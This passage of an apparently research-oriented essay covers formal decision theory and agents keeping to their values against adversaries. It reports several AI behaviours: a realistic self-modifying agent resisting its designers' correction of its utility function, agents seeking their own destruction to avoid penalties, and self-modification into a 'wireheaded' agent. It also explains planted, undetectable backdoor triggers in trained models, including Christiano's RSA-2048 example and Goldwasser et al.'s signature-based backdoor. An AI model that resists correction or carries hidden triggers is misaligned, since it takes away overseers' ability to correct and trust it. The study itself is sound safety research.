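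Omega would be less powerful if it had to rely on a reflective oracle. Suppose there are two boxes, and Omega asks the oracle whether the agent is more likely than not to open the first, then puts the reward in the other. The only consistent solution is for the agent to choose at even odds and for the oracle to answer at random. The agent still picks the empty box half the time, but it no longer knows which box is empty when it chooses. Hoang's Omega needs a fixed rule for ties, so Emma knows where the reward is even when all her probabilities are equal.

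### Newcomb's problem

Predictors are best known from a problem that Nozick introduced in 1969. Alice sees \$1,000 in a transparent box next to an opaque one. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Omega, the predictor, has already put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both.

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. Alice's choice can't change what is in the opaque box, so she should take both. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, and taking only the opaque box is good news about what is in it. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the opaque box is full if Alice takes it alone, and $q_2$ the probability that it is full if she takes both. By the evidential standard, she should take one box if

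$$1{,}000{,}000\,q_1 > 1{,}000{,}000\,q_2 + 1{,}000,$$

that is, if $q_1$ exceeds $q_2$ by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

In Hoang's version, Omega uses a large amount of data to estimate the probability that Alice will take one box, then puts money in the opaque box with that probability. Whether she should take one box or both depends on how much more she thinks Omega knows about her than she knows about herself. She should take both if she thinks it knows nothing more, since she then learns nothing new about the box from her choice, but only one if she thinks it knows nearly everything about how she decides.

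It is harder to say which choice goes against the agent's values. Suppose Alice wants only money and Omega predicts perfectly. If she takes both boxes, she gets \$1,000, which is all they contained when she chose. If she takes one, she gets \$1,000,000 and leaves \$1,000 behind. Judged from the moment of choice, only taking one box is an outcome violation. But if we compare policies from the start, as the definition of a fair environment does, the policy of taking both boxes does worse. The policy of refusing threats raised the same difficulty.

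Prediction can also help an agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else and treat those actions as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two exact copies play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the copies reason causally, they both defect and get 1 each. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent that knows it faces its copy can rationally cooperate, in which case both get 3.

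An adversary could presumably exploit this by pretending to be a copy of the agent, cooperating until the agent trusts it and then defecting. The agent may be quick to believe that the two are alike, because Meulemans and colleagues' simplicity prior favours worlds that take a shorter program to describe, and a world of similar agents takes a shorter program.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

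An environment can also let the agent change itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this with actions that both affect the world and select the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. The paper compares three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its future actions to come from | Given the option to rewrite itself |
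|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present policy or its future one | Makes itself impossible to disappoint |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Is indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will really have | Makes only harmless changes |

In their example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent types the command. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, the highest possible, and it no longer has a reason to win at chess. The realistic agent doesn't type the command, because it can see that its successor wouldn't care about winning, and its current utility function counts that as a loss.

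Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. They prove that if such an agent, which they call realistic, starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts also chooses optimally by the original utility function, at least after the histories that actually occur.

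Agents built on the assumption that actions can't affect the agent itself have been described as typically ignorant, which fits AIXI. An ignorant agent assumes it will keep making good decisions even after it drives into a rock and damages its own computer. If two actions are otherwise equally good, an adversary could make such an agent choose the one that ruins its program just by adding a small reward to that action.

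The theorem also assumes that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. An adversary who can inspect the agent can violate this assumption. Suppose a realistic agent expects to save 500 patients over the rest of its life, and someone credibly offers to save 1,000 others if it rewrites itself to stop caring about patients. If the agent ranks outcomes by the number of survivors and its successor would do no harm, it should accept. The successor will then ignore people it could easily save, even though the agent's original values favoured the trade.

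A realistic agent has drawbacks even without an adversary. Everitt and colleagues point out that it resists its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. If its designers made it explore or learn new values, it may rewrite itself to stop doing so. The theorem covers only changes that the agent itself makes and understands.

An adversary that edits the agent can defeat even the rule against pressing red buttons. That rule was safe because $\pi(\text{red} \mid h)$ was always zero, but if the environment can install another policy $\pi'$, the relevant probability is $\pi'(\text{red} \mid h)$, which may be 1. The rule also gives the agent no reason to protect itself from the edit, since it forbids only pressing red buttons, not becoming an agent that presses them.

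### Putting the agent in its own model

An agent can anticipate changes to itself only if its model of the world includes it. The most direct way to give AIXI such a model is to have it predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call the result *joint AIXI*. It uses a universal mixture to predict the whole sequence of actions and observations, and chooses the action with the best predicted results. A hypothesis gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as the world.

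This can distort what the agent learns. Suppose one hypothesis predicts every observation correctly but gives each of the agent's actions a probability of 0.5. Another gives each action a probability of 0.9 and each observation 0.8. At every step, the second hypothesis gains on the first by a factor of $0.9 \times 0.8/0.5 = 1.44$, though it is worse at predicting observations. A universal mixture would often contain a third hypothesis that predicts observations as well as the first and actions as well as the second, so this example alone doesn't prove that joint AIXI fails.

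Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's model can fail even in an environment that simply repeats the agent's last action, so that the agent observes 1 after outputting 1 and 0 after outputting 0. For some infinite sequence of actions, the model never reliably learns this rule, and the probability it assigns to the observations so far, given the actions, falls towards zero. AIXI's ordinary mixture includes the repeating environment as a hypothesis, so the probability it assigns to the same observations never falls below a fixed positive number. No constant factor can therefore make joint AIXI's model at least as good as the ordinary mixture in every case. The sequence of actions that causes this failure can't be computable.

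Wyeth and Hutter's positive result needs only a small change to the universal mixture, whose probabilities for the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. If these are rescaled to add up to 1 at every step, then in any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, the probability the mixture gives to the correct next observation tends to 1, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

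In these theorems, the adversary chooses the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume this worst case because joint AIXI's actions don't come from the distribution it uses to predict them. They say that joint AIXI might never produce the harmful sequence, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in practice. An environment that could dictate the agent's actions might use the sequence to confuse it, but it wouldn't need to, because it could make the agent press the wrong button directly.

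### The death of the agent

The missing probability can also be interpreted as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, as Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) do in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. If the agent's probabilities for all possible next observations add up to 0.9, it assigns a 10 per cent chance to receiving no observation. The agent needs an observation before it can act again, so if none comes, it has taken its last action.

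Martin and colleagues prove that for an agent that maximises value, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state where every reward is 0 forever. Whether death is attractive therefore depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. An agent that knows its environment and can get 0.7 at every step by staying alive avoids death. If we subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive brings −0.3 per step and death still brings 0, so the agent seeks death. Adding a constant to all rewards normally doesn't change what an agent does, but here it determines whether the agent seeks or avoids death.

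This matters for agents with sensible values. Suppose a designer gives an agent a reward of −1 whenever a patient dies and 0 otherwise. The agent could improve its expected total reward by destroying itself, even if more patients died as a result, because it would no longer receive the penalties. An agent that cared about the patients themselves would also count deaths that happened after it was destroyed.

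AIXI doesn't know its environment, and surviving makes it overconfident about its safety. Suppose two hypotheses differ only in their risk of death, which is 1 per cent at every step under the first and zero under the second. An agent has about a 5 per cent chance of surviving 300 steps under the first and is certain to survive under the second, so if it survives, its odds shift by a factor of about 20 towards the second. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk is. It may still believe that actions it has never tried are deadly. An adversary who wanted AIXI dead could therefore expose it to a small constant risk, which it would increasingly underestimate.

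A dead agent, like a motionless one, can't take a forbidden action. But if it cared about patients, the action that got it killed may have been an outcome violation.

### Violated or replaced?

Suppose an adversary edits the medicine agent's program so that it prefers patients to die. The edited agent then knowingly presses the button that destroys the medicine. It is unclear whether the original agent has acted against its values or has ceased to exist.

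In the formal model, an agent and its policy are nearly the same thing, which supports describing the edit as replacement. The adversary could have got the same result by switching the machine off and connecting a different one. Nobody would then say that the first machine had poisoned anyone. The edited agent wants the patients dead, so it isn't acting against its values either.

But this answer makes it too easy to be faithful to one's values, since an agent that rewrote its values before every crime and restored them afterwards would never act against them. Everitt and colleagues judge an agent's performance by the utility function it started with, even after that function changes. By this standard, the chess player that typed the command performs badly. They use the standard because they assume that the initial function captures what the designers want. If it doesn't, an agent whose designers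 have corrected a serious mistake in its values will also be judged badly, because everything it now does well may count against it.

How the change came about also matters to whether the agent has been replaced. Everitt and colleagues note that a standard learning algorithm follows a single policy even though what it does in a given state changes as it learns. The same is true of an agent that stops caring about patients after reading a clever argument. Its policy already specified what it would do after reading that argument, and the adversary only had to find the argument. Since the agent still follows the same policy, it is hard to say that it has been replaced. Overwriting the agent's program in memory bypasses the policy, so replacement seems the better description in that case.

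For an agent that ranks outcomes, this question often doesn't need settling. If the adversary edits every agent regardless of what the agent does, and edited agents always let the patients die, then no policy saves the patients and the environment is unfair. If the adversary edits only agents that connect to a certain network, a policy of staying offline preserves the agent's values and saves the patients. Connecting is then an outcome violation, which the original agent commits before the adversary edits it.

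Suppose the agent with the rule against pressing red buttons connects to the network, and its edited successor presses one. Because the rule is about actions, the adversary has succeeded only if the successor is still the same agent, which would then have broken its rule in a fair environment. Otherwise, the original agent never pressed a red button. Its designers could add a rule against connecting to networks, but they would need to know every way someone could edit the agent.

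## When an agent can keep to its values in every environment

Designers who can't foresee every attack can instead write down what the agent must do and ask whether any single policy does it whatever the environment does. If one exists, the requirement is realisable. Computer scientists have studied this problem, which they call reactive synthesis, since 1957, mostly for circuits and controllers. They model it as a game in which the environment can do almost anything except edit the policy.

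### Two requirements for a water tank

Suppose an agent looks after a 10-litre tank. At each step it can drain up to 2 litres, and then the environment adds some water (all amounts are whole litres). The tank also has an emergency valve, and the first requirement is that the agent never opens it. This requirement is realisable for the same reason as the rule against pressing red buttons, as long as the agent always has another available action.

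The second requirement is that the tank never overflows. If the environment can add up to 3 litres per step, no policy meets this requirement. If the tank starts empty and the environment adds 3 litres every time, the level is 3 litres after the first step and rises by at least 1 litre at each later step, so it passes 10 litres by the ninth. If the environment can add only 2 litres per step, an agent that always drains 2 never lets the tank overflow.

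We can compute this by working backwards. We start with all the levels from 0 to 10 and repeatedly cross out any level from which the environment can force the tank out of the remaining set in one step. With an inflow of up to 3, the first round removes level 10, because draining 2 and adding 3 gives 11. The next removes 9, from which the environment can force the level to 10. After nine rounds no levels are left. With an inflow of at most 2, the first round removes nothing, so every level is safe. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, demonstrates the same calculation on a circuit. The calculation is fast, taking time proportional to the size of the game's graph.

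The calculation also shows that, with an inflow of at most 2 litres, the agent can leave the drain shut at any level up to 8, but must drain at least 1 litre at level 9 and 2 litres at level 10. Draining at the full rate is a *safe default action*, meaning the agent can switch to it at any safe level and never break the requirement afterwards. The agent can pursue other goals, such as saving electricity, as long as it only takes actions after which the default still works. Engineers build some controllers this way, removing unsafe actions and leaving the rest available.

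The default is safe only if the inflow is limited, and it fails against an adversary that can add 3 litres. The agent facing the two buttons has no safe default.

### From Church to Rosner

In 1957, the logician Alonzo Church asked about machines that receive an endless sequence of inputs and must answer each one before seeing the next. Given a requirement $\Psi$ that relates the inputs to the outputs, is there a machine that meets it for every input sequence? Drucker and Rabinovich (2025), in *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems*, state the problem as finding an $F$ such that

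$$\forall X\; \Psi(X, F(X)),$$

where $X$ is the input sequence and $F(X)$ is the output. $F$ must be causal, so its output at time $t$ can depend only on inputs up to time $t$.

Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved the problem in 1969 for requirements written in a logic that can talk about moments in time and sets of moments. They translate the requirement into an automaton that checks inputs and outputs as they arrive, then turn the automaton into a game in which one player chooses the inputs and the other the outputs. They then work out which player wins. If it is the output player, they convert its winning strategy into a machine with finitely many internal states. The procedure always gives an answer. An agent therefore needs only a fixed, finite memory to keep to a realisable requirement of this kind, even if its adversary is cleverer.

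In the 1980s, researchers turned to temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli had introduced to describe programs using operators such as "always" and "eventually". Pnueli reports that Wolper and Emerson concluded around 1981 that a requirement is realisable if and only if it is satisfiable, meaning that at least one pair of input and output sequences fits it. Programs built on this principle work only if the environment cooperates fully. The requirement "Switch on the lamp today if and only if it will rain tomorrow" is satisfiable, but whatever a machine does with the lamp, tomorrow's weather can make that the wrong choice.

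Rules can also be realisable individually but not together, even if they pass Ruth Marcus's test for consistency. Suppose one rule requires the agent to open the drain whenever a red light is on, and another forbids it to open the drain while a green light is on. These rules pass Marcus's test because the agent can obey both in a world where the lights never come on together. But it can't obey both in an environment that turns on both lights at once.

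In 1988, Roni Rosner argued that a realisable requirement should hold in every environment, including adversarial ones. He then showed that deciding whether a requirement is realisable can take time that is doubly exponential in its length. The first exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton that is allowed to guess, and the second from converting that automaton into one that doesn't guess. Ignoring constants, a formula of length 5 takes $2^{2^5}$, or about 4 billion, steps, and a formula of length 6 takes about 18 billion billion. No algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. This is still better than for Büchi and Landweber's logic, where no fixed stack of exponentials bounds the time needed.

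A standard example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource between two clients. In Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, the arbiter must eventually answer every request and never serve both clients at once. Giving the resource to each client in turn forever meets both requirements without using the requests as input, so this arbiter, like the constant agent, doesn't need to respond to its environment.

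In Pnueli's version, a client keeps the resource until it chooses to release it. The requirement that every client eventually gets the resource is unrealisable because the first client may never release it. Designers can make the requirement realisable by adding an assumption about the environment, so that it becomes "if every client eventually releases the resource, then every client eventually gets it". An assumption like this can leave a loophole, because an "if … then" statement is also true when the "if" part is false. For example, an agent that must prevent overflows for as long as the pump works could satisfy that requirement by breaking the pump.

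### When nobody can win

If both players see every move, the game is *determined*, which means that one of them has a winning strategy. For a game with a fixed number of moves, this follows from logic alone. Suppose the agent moves first, each player moves twice, and the agent has no winning strategy. Then whatever the agent does first, the environment has a reply that leaves it able to make the agent lose, whatever the agent does second. Those replies are a winning strategy for the environment. Infinite games need a much harder proof, which Donald Martin gave in 1975 for a class that includes every game where the agent's requirement can be written in temporal logic.

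A strategy for the environment says what happens after each history and action, so it is itself an environment in the sense of the formal model. With $D(\pi,\mu)$ again meaning that policy $\pi$ acts against its values in $\mu$, determinacy says that for deterministic policies

$$\exists \pi\, \forall \mu\; \neg D(\pi,\mu) \quad\text{or}\quad \exists \mu\, \forall \pi\; D(\pi,\mu).$$

When a requirement is unrealisable, there is one environment in which every agent violates it, so the adversary doesn't need to know anything about the agent it faces. For example, no policy can keep the tank from overflowing when it gains 3 litres at every step, so that environment is unfair.

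Determinacy can fail if we allow only fair environments. An adversary could destroy the medicine every time by rewiring the buttons after the press, but that would be unfair. A fair adversary has to fix the wiring before the press and then keep it secret.

| | Left button is safe | Right button is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Agent presses left | Patients live | Patients die |
| Agent presses right | Patients die | Patients live |

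Each deterministic policy fails to save the patients under one of the two wirings, but no single wiring defeats both policies. *How Good Is a Strategy in a Game With Nature?* (2020) states the general point that neither player may have a winning strategy in a two-player game with hidden information, even if the game is finite and one player only has to reach a certain set of positions.

To keep to its values in every fair environment, an agent needs a policy that succeeds wherever any policy does, which we can call a dominant policy. Such a policy can still fail in environments where every other policy fails too. For any given values, every agent has a fair environment that defeats it exactly when no dominant policy exists.

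A dominant policy sometimes exists, even for values about outcomes. Suppose the inflow to the tank can reach 3 litres but follows a timetable that the agent's actions don't affect. Draining at the full rate is then dominant, because it never leaves more water in the tank than another policy would. The tank may still overflow, but only when no policy could have prevented it.

No policy is dominant any more if the inflow can depend on what the agent does, because the tank then becomes another version of heaven and hell. Suppose the tank is half full at the start, and the adversary adds 3 litres at every step if the agent drained any water at the first step, and nothing otherwise. This environment is fair, because an agent that leaves the drain shut has no overflow, but the agent that always drains floods the cellar. For an agent that leaves the drain shut at the first step, the adversary reverses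 the rule and adds water only if the agent drained none at that step.

We can still decide whether a requirement is realisable when a single agent sees only some of the inputs, because the agent can track every position the game might be in and plan over sets of positions. Finkbeiner reports that for requirements in temporal logic, this still takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Pnueli and Rosner found that the problem becomes undecidable when two cooperating agents each receive information that the other lacks, so no algorithm can tell in every case whether such a pair could meet a shared requirement.

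### Guarantees with probabilities

In the button game, the agent can guarantee itself a one-half probability of winning by tossing a coin, and the adversary can prevent it from doing better by also tossing a coin. Neither can guarantee a win, so the value of the game is one half.

Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, study this situation with a finite list of possible environments. The agent sees the current state and knows the list, but nobody tells it which environment it is in. It needs one policy with a guarantee that holds in every environment on the list. They give the example of guidelines for a medical treatment that must work for two groups of patients whom doctors can't tell apart. The patients' reactions during treatment may or may not reveal their group.

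A theorem by Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, connects the adversary's choice with a random draw. Let $P^\pi_\mu$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ meets the requirement in environment $\mu$, and let $b$ be a probability distribution over the list. Then

$$\sup_\pi \min_\mu P^\pi_\mu = \inf_b \sup_\pi \sum_\mu b(\mu)\,P^\pi_\mu.$$

The left side is the best guarantee the agent can have against an adversary that knows its policy. The right side is what the best policy achieves when the environment is drawn from the worst distribution for the agent. In the button example, if the left button is safe with probability $b$, the best policy succeeds with probability $\max(b, 1-b)$. This is lowest at $b = 1/2$, where it is one half. An adversary therefore gains nothing from knowing the agent's policy if the agent has chosen it well.

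If the agent wants certainty, the exact distribution doesn't matter either, as long as it gives every environment on the list some probability. A policy with an average failure rate of zero then never fails in any of them. A low average also limits how often the policy can fail in each environment. For example, if each has at least a 1 per cent chance and the policy fails once in 10,000 times on average, it can't fail more than once in 100 times in any one of them.

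Bordais and Raskin illustrate the model with a deck that contains two types of card, one twice as common as the other. The player draws as often as it likes and then guesses which type is more common. After one draw, it can be right with probability 2/3. Guessing the majority type in 25 draws raises this to about 0.96. With enough draws, the player can get the probability as close to 1 as it likes, but never to 1, because the less common type can still come up more often.

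*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) calls a guarantee like this limit-sure and uses "almost-sure" only for a probability of exactly 1. An agent with a limit-sure guarantee can choose how small a risk to take, but a smaller risk requires a longer wait. If the environment makes the agent guess after the first draw, its probability of success falls back to 2/3.

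### Regret against an adversary

An agent that can't guarantee a good outcome may still be able to guarantee that it does nearly as well as the best fixed action in hindsight. The algorithm Exp3 does this when the agent repeatedly chooses among $k$ actions and sees only the loss of the action it took. In one common version, it keeps an estimate $\hat L_i$ of the total loss it would have had from always taking action $i$, and chooses that action with probability

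$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\eta \hat L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta \hat L_j}},$$

where $\eta$ controls how quickly it reacts. If it takes action $i$ and loses $\ell$, it adds $\ell/p_i$ to $\hat L_i$ and leaves the other estimates alone. Dividing by $p_i$ compensates for the rounds in which the agent didn't try that action, so each estimate is correct on average.

If no loss is greater than 1, the expected regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{7Tk\ln k}$, whatever the sequence of losses. With two buttons and 10,000 rounds, this is about 312, or 3 per cent of the rounds. A deterministic algorithm can't have such a guarantee, because an adversary could give a loss of 1 to the button the algorithm is about to press and 0 to the other. The algorithm would lose 10,000, while pressing one of the two buttons every round would have lost at most 5,000.

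Comparing an agent with a fixed action can make the agent look better than it is. Suppose the safe button alternates between left and right. Always pressing the same button fails 5,000 times in 10,000 rounds, so Exp3's guarantee allows about 5,300 failures. Alternating with the safe button would never have failed. The environment is fair, yet the agent could destroy the medicine in half the rounds without exceeding its regret bound.

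An algorithm can even lower its regret by provoking the adversary. In an example from Arora and colleagues, the player finds an action that always leads the adversary to make every action lose 1 in the next round. If the player keeps taking this action, it loses 1 per round, but its regret stops growing because the player has made every alternative lose 1 as well.

Policy regret avoids this by letting the adversary react to the alternative, but no algorithm can keep it low against an adversary with unlimited memory. The adversary can pick the action that the player is most likely to take first, then impose a loss of 1 in every round if the player starts with it and no loss otherwise. Over $T$ rounds with $k$ possible actions, expected policy regret is then at least $T/k$, which is 1,000 for 10,000 rounds and ten actions.

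Arora and colleagues also describe an adversary designed for Exp3. It runs its own copy of the algorithm and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 gives it. With two buttons, these probabilities approach one half, so Exp3 keeps losing about half a point per round. Someone who always pressed the left button would soon lose very little per round, because the adversary's copy would give that button a smaller and smaller probability, and the loss would shrink with it.

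*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) shows that low policy regret doesn't imply low ordinary regret. One example is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before: 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. The opponent cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move. An agent that always cooperates gets 3 per round, and in a long game no other fixed action does better, so it has no policy regret. But its ordinary regret grows by 2 per round, because defecting against a cooperating opponent would have given it 5. An agent that always defects has no ordinary regret, even though it soon gets only 1 per round.

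Learning can be slow even when no mistake is permanent. Suppose a terminal accepts a password of 20 binary digits and resets after each wrong attempt, so the agent can always try again. Typing the right digits takes only 20 steps, but an agent that doesn't know the password needs about half a million attempts on average.

### Planning for the worst environment

An agent can also build the worst case into its decisions. Given a set $\mathcal{C}$ of environments it considers possible, it follows the policy

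$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{C}} V^\pi_\mu.$$

Suppose the room with the two buttons also has a cupboard with enough medicine for 60 of the hundred patients, and the agent has time for only one attempt to help. AIXI again presses the left button because it expects to save 80 people, but the adversary has wired that button to destroy the medicine. The worst-case agent opens the cupboard because it can save 60 patients that way, while choosing a button by coin toss would save 50 on average.

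If AIXI opens the cupboard, sixty patients live under either wiring. If its probabilities were right and nobody was working against it, this caution would lead to 20 more deaths on average. Like Jill's choice of drug B, opening the cupboard is an outcome violation under both wirings, but a limited one, since the safe button would have saved only 40 more people.

Whether the rule helps depends on which environments are in the set. If the patients die in one of them whatever the agent does, every policy has the same worst case and the rule can't be used to choose a policy. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the set leaves out the adversary's environment.

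*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, extends the worst-case rule to agents that learn. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to every possible observation, but an infra-Bayesian one can specify some features of the environment and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "the inflow never exceeds 2 litres" covers inflows far too complicated for the agent to compute, including ones that depend on a simulation of the agent. The agent chooses its policy as if an opponent, called Murphy, will pick the worst environment the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis is true, the agent can expect at least the value it planned for.

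Learning complicates the rule, because the worst environment after an observation may differ from the worst one beforehand. Suppose a light will be red or green with equal probability. If it is red, the agent presses one of the two buttons. If it is green, there is nothing to press, and the hundred patients live only if the right button is safe. A plan to press left after a red light saves 50 patients on average, whichever button is safe. A plan to toss a coin instead saves 75 on average if the right button is safe but only 25 if the left one is, so its guarantee is worse.

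But once the light turns red, an agent that ignores the green case sees only the original two-button problem. Tossing a coin now guarantees 50 on average, while pressing left guarantees nothing, so the agent abandons the better plan. An infra-Bayesian agent remembers how well each environment would have turned out after a green light, and presses left. Like the agent that refuses threats, it violates decision-tree separability, because outcomes it can no longer reach still affect its choice.

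Infra-Bayesianism can also handle predictors such as Omega. It adds an imaginary, infinite reward whenever Omega's prediction is wrong. Murphy always picks the worst case for the agent, so it never picks these. Taking only the opaque box is then worth \$1,000,000, and taking both is worth \$1,000. But the theory doesn't remove traps, so an agent at the door to heaven or hell still needs something like a reliable adviser.

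### The price of safety

The easiest way for an agent to keep to its values is often to do nothing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test environments in which an inactive agent is always safe. In one of them, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. A score the agent can't see also subtracts 10 points if it pushes a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out. On that hidden score, an agent that takes ten steps and leaves the box in a corner gets about 30. An agent that stays still, by walking into a wall for all 100 steps, gets −100.

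The designers of the tests intended this, because they wanted the hidden score to measure everything they cared about, and an agent that never reaches its goal achieves little of that.

A subtler approach penalises the agent for making the world different from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Leike and colleagues point out that this goes wrong when doing nothing leads to a bad outcome. The agent may avoid its task, or complete it and then restore the bad outcome. At the buttons, where the patients die by default, if the penalty is strong enough, the agent could deliver the medicine and then make sure the patients die anyway.

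Designers can also give the agent values that concern only its own conduct. No agent can guarantee that the tank never overflows against an inflow of 3 litres, but it can follow the rule "drain at the full rate whenever the level is above 8" whatever the inflow, even if the tank overflows and floods the cellar. That may be the right rule to give a machine, since its owners can check it and no adversary can make the machine break it. But following the rule isn't enough for an agent that already cares about the cellar, because an adversary can still flood it.

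## Finding such an environment, in theory and for trained systems

The tank's owners can check that their machine obeys the draining rule, because they wrote its short program. If somebody hands them a long program they didn't write, they first have to find out whether it ever breaks the rule.

An adversary who wants the program to take a forbidden action has the same problem, because they must find a history after which the program takes that action. Such a history may exist even if nobody can find it.

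### Searching through histories

Suppose a deterministic program always chooses its next action in finite time and receives one of two observations at each step. A tester can try every possible sequence of observations, starting with the shortest. If some sequence makes the program press the red button, the tester will eventually find it, though finding a press that comes after 40 observations could take about 2 trillion runs. If no such sequence exists, the search never ends, so the tester can't use it to confirm that the program never presses the button.

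Reading the code may settle the matter sooner, but no method of reading code works for every program. Suppose a checker could take any program, always finish, and always determine correctly whether the program would ever press red. Somebody could then write an agent that starts by running the checker on the agent's own code. (A standard trick lets a program contain a copy of itself.) If the checker returns "safe", the agent presses red, and if it returns "unsafe", the agent never does. The checker is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

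*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to AI systems. The argument is an instance of Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1953. By this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on what a program computes and some programs have it while others lack it.

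*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no effective verifier can certify safe behaviour over all inputs. This is true of a verifier that has to handle every program, but some individual programs are easy to certify, such as one whose only instruction is "press green".

The same paper uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some agents are safe even though a given system of mathematics can't prove it. One such agent presses green at every step while checking one more possible proof in a system that proves only true statements. If it finds a proof that it will never press red, it presses red. Such a proof would therefore have a false conclusion, so none exists. The agent never presses red, but the system can't prove this. We can prove it only by assuming that the system never proves anything false, which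 the system can't prove either.

Melo and colleagues recommend designing systems that are easy to check instead of trying to check arbitrary ones. Designers can start with parts they know are safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. They can also add a filter that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. A filter that blocks red presses is trivial to write. For vaguer values, somebody has to write the filter's test, which Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty. A filter also can't stop the agent from pressing the button that destroys the medicine unless it has information about how the buttons are wired.

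An algorithm can decide whether a requirement in temporal logic is realisable, meaning that some policy meets it. But knowing that such a policy exists doesn't tell us whether a particular program meets the requirement.

### Finite networks

The impossibility proof relies on programs that can run for any length of time on inputs of any length. An ordinary neural network takes an input of fixed size and does a fixed amount of computation. If the input has $L$ bits, a tester can find out whether any input makes the network act against its values by trying all $2^L$ of them. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about $10^{236}$ inputs, which is too many to try.

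A tester could hope for a shortcut, but there is probably none that always works. Many networks are built from units that output $\max(0, x)$. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, such units can compute the basic operations of logic:

$$\text{not } x = 1-x, \qquad x \text{ and } y = \max(0,\,x+y-1), \qquad x \text{ or } y = 1-\max(0,\,1-x-y).$$

A network can therefore contain any logical formula and press red exactly when the formula is true. Finding an input that makes it press red then means finding values that make the formula true, which is the best-known NP-complete problem. Checking a proposed answer is quick, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists. The search may be much easier for particular networks. Melo and colleagues mention a method that examines whole regions of inputs where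 the network behaves linearly, instead of one input at a time.

Agents are harder to check than single networks because they usually run a network in a loop. Even if each step finishes, the loop may go on forever, so Melo and colleagues want designers to make such systems reach a final state within a limited number of steps. They note that a computer with a million bits of memory has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, and suggest something like $2^{80}$ as a tractable limit. A tester who examined a billion states per second would still need about 38 million years to get through $2^{80}$ of them.

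### Triggers nobody can find

Sometimes we can be certain that a harmful input exists and still have no realistic way to find it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has published. Suppose a system behaves as badly as possible if its input contains two numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048, and behaves well otherwise. The system can check the product in a fraction of a second, but finding the input means factoring RSA-2048, which no known method can do on existing computers in a reasonable time.

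Christiano was addressing adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that make the first one misbehave, and the designers train the first system not to misbehave on them. In this case the search finds nothing, so the designers have nothing to correct, and they could run the system for years without a failure.

An adversary who may choose any environment can defeat this system, because some environment displays the two primes. That environment's program is simple, since it only has to store one prime of about 1,000 bits and can get the other by division. The system is therefore safe only from adversaries with limited computing power, and perhaps only for a while. A quantum computer with fewer than a million noisy qubits might factor a number of this size in under a week, although nobody has built one that large.

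The example is contrived, and a programmer who read the code would probably notice the 617-digit number. Training, however, produces a mass of numerical weights that nobody wrote and few people can read. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone can hide a trigger in those weights too.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns a classifier that performs well in the bank's tests, but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

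Their first construction works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier gives the original answer unless the input carries a valid signature. Someone without the key who can only submit applications and see the answers can't feasibly find an input on which the two classifiers differ. Seeing altered applications doesn't help them make a new one.

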